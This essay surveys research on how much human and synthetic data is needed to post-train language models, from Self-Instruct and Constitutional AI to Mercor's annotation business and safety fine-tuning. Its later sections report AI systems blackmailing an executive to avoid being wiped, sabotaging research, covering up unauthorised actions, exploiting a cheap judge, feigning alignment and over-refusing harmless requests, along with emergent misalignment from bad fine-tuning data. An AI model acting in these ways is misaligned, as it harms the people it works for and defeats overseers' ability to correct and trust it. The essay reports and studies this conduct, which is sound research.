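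The same paper also reports that, for one of the 1-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning increased the share of maths problems solved within 16 attempts from 34.5% to 45.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries on average has a 28% chance of solving it within 16. If training raises its success rate to one in five, that chance rises to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Testing with any fixed number of attempts can't distinguish a problem the model is unable to solve from one it solves very rarely.

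The algorithm gives some support to the sharpening view. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain a correct one only 1.6% of the time, and the rest of the time there is nothing to reinforce. In the single-problem experiments, the two problems whose listed answer the model almost never produced gave the smallest gains. But this only limits what the model can learn at a given moment. Over a long run, practice on easier problems can bring harder ones within reach, and the model can then learn from those.

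Either way, the model doesn't need people to write out solutions. The disagreement matters more for how much the model depends on text people wrote earlier. Qi's team varied how much maths text its models saw before post-training. Without any maths text, reinforcement learning sometimes left a model worse than supervised training alone had, judged by its most common answer in 16 attempts. The benefit of reinforcement learning grew as the team added maths text, up to 42 billion tokens.

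## If so few examples suffice, why do developers still pay for human data?

The market for human data grew even though, by 2025, developers could have a language model write demonstrations and, in maths or programming, have a program check the results. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to help train AI models, had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of large general-purpose models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

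These developers had every reason to replace people with cheaper machines, and to some extent they could. Methods for doing so date from 2022.

### Growing a dataset from 175 tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own instruction data. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example of it done correctly. A program then repeated four steps:

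1. It put eight instructions in GPT-3's prompt, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into those that ask for one of a few fixed labels and those that don't.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each. For tasks with fixed labels it wrote the answer first, because otherwise it favoured one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.
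4. The program threw out obviously faulty examples and any instruction too similar to an existing one, then added the rest to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each one a person had written. A team member checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen tasks from Super-Natural Instructions from 6.8 to 39.9, where the score measures overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions closer to what users ask for, the GPT-3 model trained on its own output gave acceptable answers about five percentage points less often than InstructGPT.

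GPT-3 was a base model, so the 52,445 instructions it generated did not depend on anyone's earlier demonstrations or rankings, and the saving in labour was real. The dataset worked well even though 42% of its answers were bad. This also fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct.

Adding more of this data did little after about 16,000 instructions, but better answers helped. When the team had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, the fine-tuned GPT-3 improved by another 10%. That improvement depended on human labels, because OpenAI had used them to train the model that rewrote the answers.

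### Demonstrations at a cent each

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) generated the data for *Alpaca* with the better model from the start. They gave the same 175 tasks to text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained OpenAI model that LIMA was later compared with, and it produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

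The cent spent on each Alpaca example paid for computing, but not for the demonstrations and rankings OpenAI had already bought to make text-davinci-003 good at answering. OpenAI's terms of use also barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues gave for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca.

A near-tie with five judges also doesn't mean that Alpaca had caught up. Gudibande's team soon found that models trained this way copy style much better than knowledge. Alpaca itself gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

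Copying a better model's answers is still worthwhile for a developer who is behind, but it is less useful to one whose model is the best available, since there is no better model to copy.

### Replacing the judge

Anthropic tried replacing human comparisons instead of demonstrations. It had paid crowd workers to compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model make the harmlessness comparisons, guided by a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

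The method starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then gets one prompt to identify what is harmful about its answer and another to rewrite it. The new version calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The team repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers.

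In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a judge model compares them as options A and B. One of the principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". If the judge gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, the reward model trains on those probabilities, which worked much better than counting A as the winner. The team made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

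Crowd workers preferred the resulting model to one trained with human labels for harm. However, the test put the human labels at a disadvantage because Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers since collecting them. The original workers had chosen the more harmless response, so they often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the test, Anthropic told workers to prefer responses that explained their objections.

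Written principles are also easier to change. Researchers can edit a principle in minutes, whereas changing what a set of human comparisons rewards requires people to make new comparisons. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too much, it became harsh or added stock phrases telling hostile users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

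The model replaced only part of the human labour. In the basic version, the judge was a pretrained model with no preference training, so its choices didn't depend on earlier human comparisons. But the model that wrote and revised the first answers had been trained with RLHF, which uses human comparisons, and that model also served as the judge in a variant where the judge reasoned before choosing.

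| Method | New or existing human data it used | What a model produced | Labels already in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | 52,445 instructions with answers | None |
| Alpaca | The same 175 tasks | 52,000 demonstrations | OpenAI's demonstrations and preference data |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles, 42,496 harmful prompts, 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | 140,335 more harmful prompts, 182,831 harmlessness comparisons | None in the basic judge; helpfulness comparisons in the model that revised answers |

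Developers also needed people to judge whether the training had worked. Anthropic collected another 18,409 human comparisons just to evaluate the models at various points in training.

### Fifty comparisons for every demonstration

In 2023, Meta was still buying human data in large quantities. It collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration (*Llama 2*, 2023).

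Meta's experience with demonstrations was similar to LIMA's. It got notably better results when it set aside millions of public examples and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors. The team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model trained on such data, and was surprised that the model's were often just as good. It stopped collecting demonstrations and moved more of the annotators' effort to comparing answers.

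A model that already writes as well as its annotators has little to gain by imitating them, but they can still judge which of its answers is better. Each judgement took more than a few seconds, because the annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, picked one and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. The average conversation had about four turns.

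Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because the reward model could quickly become inaccurate as the chat model changed. It needed new comparisons before each round, but it also kept older ones in the training mix, although Christiano had worried that old judgements might be of little use for a new model. Meta also included other organisations' public comparisons and saw no harm from them.

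A model couldn't have fully replaced these annotators in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with them on 58.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and Meta's reward model, which had the advantage of training on similar judgements, agreed on 63.2%. Neither figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the pairs were close in quality. When annotators had marked one response as significantly better, Meta's reward model agreed 80.7% of the time.

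The reward models were also still improving as the data grew, which Meta took as a sign that more annotations would help. It expected a more accurate reward model to lead directly to a better chat model.

For Llama 3, Meta mixed the two sources more closely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons and new demonstrations, some written by the latest version of the model. Annotators sometimes edited the better response, which produced a ranking with the edited version first, the original second and the rejected response third. As the model improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts aimed at its remaining weaknesses.

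The number of comparisons is harder to determine. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports 1.4 million for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it finds only Meta's general statement that it had improved the quantity and quality of its data. DeepSeek used a model instead of people to make the comparisons for R1.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Early in the AI boom, companies such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Mercor was one of the first to recruit highly skilled Americans and pay them large sums. In *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, Palazzolo describes experts in fields like software engineering, law and medicine who rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach.

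Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualising scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, so for a company growing this fast, the figures are well above what it has actually taken in. They also include the contractors' pay.

About two-thirds of the revenue goes to contractors, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"*, a Chinese article that draws on The Information's coverage. That would be around $410 million for the first half of 2026. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would pay for about 4.1 million hours, some 200 times the 20,000 hours that went into InstructGPT. The work was for many customers and models, but this is only one supplier, and Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

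We can't tell from the revenue how many labels the developers bought, because labels vary so much in price. The $100 spent on one hour of a lawyer's time would have bought nearly 14,000 of the quick comparisons in Christiano's 2017 experiments, if the people making them were paid the minimum wage.

Mercor's own claims need some caution, since it profits when people believe that human data is valuable. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". The same post announces a $750 million investment that values the company at $20 billion, and says that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train AI models. If five million people had shared the $410 million equally, each would have earned about $82 in six months, so most presumably do little or no work for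 Mercor.

Customers' actual spending is better evidence, although it shows only what they expected to gain. The business also depends on a few large buyers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July.

Mercor's plans suggest that developers increasingly want people to define and check work, as well as do it. Foody says some of the new money will go into evaluations, which measure how well a model does a job, and environments where agents can practise. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

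An accountant could write a demonstration of how to reconcile a set of invoices, or help build a copy of the accounting software with some invoices in it and a test for whether the books balance at the end. An agent can attempt the task in this second environment thousands of times, and so can later agents. The test gives developers a verifiable reward, like the answer keys for R1-Zero's maths problems, for a type of work that didn't have one. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain areas, but people still have to know what the job involves and what counts as doing it properly.

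Companies also want records of work that people have already done. In one advertisement, Mercor sought a start-up founder or technology chief who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". LIMA's Stack Exchange answers were existing work too, but they were public and free.

### Making expert feedback go further

Nobody can write a simple test for whether a short story is good, and a capable judge may have time to read only a small share of a model's output. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) looked for ways to train with less expert feedback in such cases.

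Their method updates Christiano's idea of an evaluator that learns from people while it trains the system. A cheap judge, based on the same model that is being trained, scores every output. After a while, the judge's scores keep rising while the expert rates the outputs lower, as happened with Stiennon's summaries. The researchers then collect the expert's written comments on the latest outputs, use them to correct the judge, and continue training.

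They tried this with 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and with plans for alignment research experiments by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus, which made it possible to find out what unlimited expert feedback would achieve. Training on the expert's scores for every output raised its ratings by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The researchers measured other methods against those gains:

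share of the gap recovered = (rating with limited feedback − starting rating) / (rating with unlimited feedback − starting rating)

| How the cheap judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, stopped before ratings fell | 8% | 39% |
| Grading criteria in its prompt, based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times less feedback | About 35%, with 30 times less |
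| Fine-tuning on a smaller amount of feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |
| Fine-tuning on a larger amount | 100%, with 3 times less | 100% |

The fine-tuning results are impressive, but the result for grading criteria on research plans is less so, because the cheap judge did at least as well without the criteria. A more capable model may have already learned most of what a short list of criteria contains.

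Written comments were much more useful than scores. When the cheap judge learned to predict only the expert's scores, the model being trained began to exploit it within 200 steps. A judge that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. Choosing which outputs to send to the expert didn't help, even when the researchers picked those on which the cheap judge was least consistent or most often wrong. Diddee and Ippolito had similar trouble beating random selection for instruction data.

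Most of the expert's effort in the grading-criteria experiments went into checking the criteria. Ten graded outputs were enough to write a set of criteria, but the researchers used 800 for the stories and 960 for the plans to find which of several sets best matched the expert's grades.

The reduction also starts from a very high figure. Unlimited feedback on the stories meant about 150,000 scores, and a twentieth of that is still about 7,500 pieces of written feedback. If a human expert spent half an hour on each, making a small model better at short stories would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

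Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification. A small model may also learn another model's judgement more easily than a person's, especially when both models come from the same company, as Haiku and Opus do.

### Scarce, or cheap enough to keep buying?

Developers might keep paying for human data because a shortage of it is holding their models back. They might also pay because it costs so little compared with their other expenses that even a small improvement is worth the money.

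Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and $200 million on human data. Doubling the human data would cost the same as buying 2% more computing. The developer should buy the extra data if it would improve the model more than the extra computing would, even if the improvement is barely noticeable. So spending on human data could grow quickly even if human data isn't the main limit on progress.

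Data has sometimes cost more than computing. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the human labels were worth more than the computing, and Alpaca's demonstrations cost up to $500, while its training cost less than $100. But the leading developers now spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and those that are Mercor customers paid it a total of about $560 million in six months. That gap makes the second explanation quite plausible.

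The evidence from training is mixed. Llama 2's reward models improved with more comparisons, which supports the first explanation, but they also improved with more parameters. If a shortage of labels had been what limited them, a larger model shouldn't have helped. The reward models that Stiennon's team trained on Reddit summaries also improved with both.

The case for a real shortage of human data is stronger in work that is hard to check. More computing wouldn't have helped DeepSeek with preference-based rewards, because longer training only taught its model to exploit them. In the story-writing experiments, longer training against an uncorrected judge made the stories worse, while new expert comments allowed further progress, as one would expect if expert feedback were the limiting factor.

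Developers pay lawyers, doctors and engineers to judge answers, even though they could buy quick comparisons from crowd workers for far less per judgement, or get them from a model for almost nothing. This also suggests that developers are short of people who can tell whether difficult work is right, although a company with plenty of money might pay for experts just in case they help.

Mercor has forecast that the share of its revenue from developers of large models will fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030, as other businesses pay to adapt models to their own work. The forecast comes from fundraising material and would reassure investors worried about Mercor's dependence on a few buyers. But Foody sensibly argues that these businesses might need human data however good the models get, because no model comes with knowledge of how a particular company does things.

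## Do a few examples also suffice for safe behaviour and values?

Most of the small-data results concern requests that an assistant should fulfil. But users also ask for harmful things or leave the purpose of a request unclear, and an agent can face situations unlike anything in its training. A model that has learned to follow instructions isn't necessarily prepared for these cases.

Lin and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety separately when they tested URIAL. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, out of 5.

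| Set-up | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Examples similar to the question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Examples chosen for their similarity to the question made the model almost as helpful as the official chat version but only slightly safer. URIAL's three fixed examples, one of which shows a refusal to help torture a friend, improved both helpfulness and safety. With the eight-example version, which adds one example each for maths, coding, poetry, procedures and safety, the safety score came close to perfect, but all the other scores fell, depth the most (from 3.88 to 3.68).

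Llama-2-70B could apparently respond safely without an example of a refusal in its prompt. It scored 1.50 for safety when given only the question, and 4.88 when the prompt began with a general description of a harmless assistant that may decline controversial requests and included a single example, about renewable energy. The base model seems to have already been able to roughly imitate such an assistant.

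But a model that refused everything could also get full marks for safety. The official Llama-2-70B chat model scored 5.00, and it refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

LIMA's results were weaker. Zhou and colleagues included 13 toxic or malicious prompts in its training data and tested the finished model on 30 sensitive ones. It responded safely to 24 of them (80%). Ten of the 30 had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to six of those, compared with 18 of the other 20.

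Ten prompts are too few to estimate the rate reliably, since six successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The type of failure is more informative. LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. Thirteen examples may be enough to show a model what a refusal looks like, but they can't cover many of the ways people disguise what they want.

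### A thousand examples of refusing

Later researchers applied the LIMA approach to safety. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and often complied with harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples. The models' safety scores rose by an average of 40%, while their scores on reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1%.

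For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average share of safe responses across four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%. The official instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 80.7%. On one of the four tests, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the share rose from 50.0% to 87.6%.

The team started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. It wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, based on rules that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had published. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every instruction with the relevant policy in its prompt, reasoning about the policy before it replied. GPT-4o graded the answers on three criteria, and only 2,368 got ten out of ten on all three. A program thinned out the most common sources and categories until 1,000 examples were left.

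People wrote the policies and some of the harmful instructions, but none of the 1,000 responses. As with LIMO and s1, the small final dataset was drawn from a much larger pool and relied on other developers' models.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports that training on 700 examples selected from a set of 40,000 gave about the same safety as training on all of them. The selection method mattered a great deal, since matching that result took 5,616 examples when a language model acted as judge and 21,566 when a set of rules was used.

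These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well. The models could already recognise many harmful requests, and training on a small dataset made them usually refuse those requests. But further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes.

### Blackmail, sabotage and good advice

In both studies, the training and the tests covered much the same situation, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model should decline. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in different situations, as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes responded by blackmailing him.

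Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on its pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, much as GPT-3 had treated the moon-landing question as the start of a list. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

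An obvious remedy is to train the model on similar dilemmas. The team had Claude generate about 10,000 of them, with answers in which the assistant resists the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
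|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, even though each one showed an assistant turning down a temptation very like those in the tests. The researchers then had Claude write new answers under an extra instruction, for example to act openly and oppose deception, and removed that instruction before training. The new answers more often discussed why the tempting action was wrong, and training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

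The researchers also tried selecting answers with the preference model they used for RLHF, which worked even worse than the first set. They suspect that this model was bad at judging proper behaviour in such situations. If so, this is the problem people worried about in early alignment plans, that judges can't tell good from bad, except that here the judge was a model standing in for people.

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, without using tools. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the test.

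The quality of the conversations depended heavily on a rewriting step. After drafting each one, Claude reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

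Training on the test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the three tests but not on a separate automated audit, in which the advice-trained model did best overall. A model trained this way can therefore score low on the tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic saw signs of this in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

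### Teaching a model who it is

The success of the advice data led Kutasov's team to teach the constitution more directly. The constitution is a 20,000-word document about Claude's values, character and ethical framework (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare). Claude generated many documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text, some of them discussions of the constitution and others stories about AIs that behave well. The team trained a base model on these documents before a short round of ordinary chat training.

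With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (This experiment started from a base model and counted only blackmail, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers expect more documents to help further, so they haven't found that a small number is enough.

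The format also mattered, as the same information taught the model the constitution's contents less effectively when rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model picks up facts from documents in pretraining and learns how to use them from chats. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic report in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that models generalised better from later alignment training if they had first been taught the content of such a document.

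Claude improved faster on the three tests when the team added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to its harmlessness training. This variety helped even though the users' requests stayed the same and none of them required a tool.

The advice set has four times as many tokens as LIMA's, and the other sets are far larger. But Claude wrote nearly all of this data, just as models wrote the revisions and judgements for Constitutional AI. Apart from the constitution, people mainly supplied the plan for generating the data, the instructions to Claude and the tests. A small amount of human writing had a large effect, provided that it explained the reasons for good behaviour and that a model could turn it into millions of tokens of examples.

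### How far good behaviour carries over

The training in *Teaching Claude Why* took a lot of trial and error, but AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. An agent would search the literature, propose a method with its own training data, and train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU.

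The best methods reduced all ten failures significantly. The improvements also carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked on, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. But someone had already noticed each type of failure and built a public benchmark for it, so the agents could see immediately whether an idea worked.

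Failures that nobody has thought to test are harder to deal with. About seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

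This is consistent with the results from Kutasov's team, who also found that the most obvious training generalised badly. They present the advice and constitution data as exceptions that took many attempts to find. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. They also say they can't fully explain why their methods work.

### Bad examples spread too

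Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, or on computer code with security flaws. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, or on secure code, had no such effect.

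When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect examples, the amount of misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. Most of this data was synthetic. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

The damage can also be easy to repair. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 200 benign examples removed the misalignment completely. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's usual post-training, so the examples probably restored behaviour it had learned from far more data, rather than teaching it good values from scratch.

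A likely explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the examples. Pretraining text contains both helpful and malicious characters, and on this account, training on bad medical answers makes the malicious ones more likely in every conversation. The stories about well-behaved AIs would make the helpful ones more likely. This idea extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from formats to characters, although choosing the wrong character, unlike the wrong format, has serious consequences.

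Researchers still dispute why narrow data generalises so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the question open and cites evidence that models trained on different data become misaligned in different ways. It also cites experiments in which the smallest type of LoRA adapter was enough to cause the effect. In the terms of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a fairly short program can therefore make a model better or much worse.

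### How much data, and who checks it?

Jacob Hilton, who had worked on InstructGPT, raised the general question in an Alignment Forum post, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (Hilton, 2022). He was less interested in the expense than in how the amount of data would affect its quality. He argued that even a perfect alignment method could fail if the people using it made ordinary mistakes with the data.

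If the amount of data is small, developers can examine every item closely and might even consult the public about each one. They have to delegate if it is large, which means choosing and training the people who produce the data, checking their work, and guarding against deliberate errors. One commenter gave the example of Google, which employed thousands of people to rate search results and trained them with a 200-page handbook on what makes a result good.

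Hilton gave arguments both for and against a few examples being enough. In favour, larger models need fewer examples, and data quality may matter most in the last few rounds of training. A model capable enough to understand the instruction to do what people intend would also need very little further information to follow it. On the other side, each reward conveys little information, so reinforcement learning needs a great many rewards. Models will also take on more specialised work, where specifying good behaviour takes more information. And a model that knows exactly how people will evaluate it may find it easier to exploit the evaluation.

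He estimated that recent RLHF projects had used thousands of hours of human feedback. InstructGPT used more, at 20,000 hours. One commenter wanted to stay within a hundred times the amount used for RLHF, but also thought a few hundred hours would be a good target. Hilton pointed out that these goals are very different, since a hundred times thousands of hours is hundreds of thousands. He expected developers to be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment. For a $1 billion training run, 1% would be $10 million, enough for 100,000 hours at $100 an hour.

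The commenter who suggested those targets also disagreed with Hilton's view of the problem, arguing that good data doesn't solve it without a training method that generalises well. Another pointed out that many different models can fit the same data equally well, and some of them will behave badly outside that data. A third worried that a model which becomes very capable before its alignment training might understand what people want and only pretend to want it too.

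The later evidence supports Hilton's hope that the human part could be small. At 240 words a minute, a person could read the constitution in about an hour and a half. At three-quarters of a word per token, the 3 million tokens of ethical advice would take about 156 hours, or a month of full-time work, so people could still examine them as closely as he had in mind. The 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas would take more than two years of full-time work.

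Anthropic delegated much of the checking to Claude, so Hilton's questions about whom to trust now apply to models. The team generated the advice data with Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

The evidence also supports the commenter who said that data don't determine how a model will generalise. Two of the team's datasets led to almost the same score on the three tests but different results in the wider audit. The worry about pretence is harder to test, and may become even harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less evidence for people who read that reasoning.

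Examining each item closely may also be less useful than Hilton hoped. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to individual training examples. Measurements of which examples are harmful are broadly similar across models, but the most influential examples vary with the model's family and size. A reviewer would therefore need to know which model the data were for.

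It is just as hard to tell from individual good examples how much they will improve a model's behaviour. Training on about 10,000 dilemmas lowered Claude's misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though the assistant did the right thing in every one. A reviewer who checked them individually would have had little reason to reject any.
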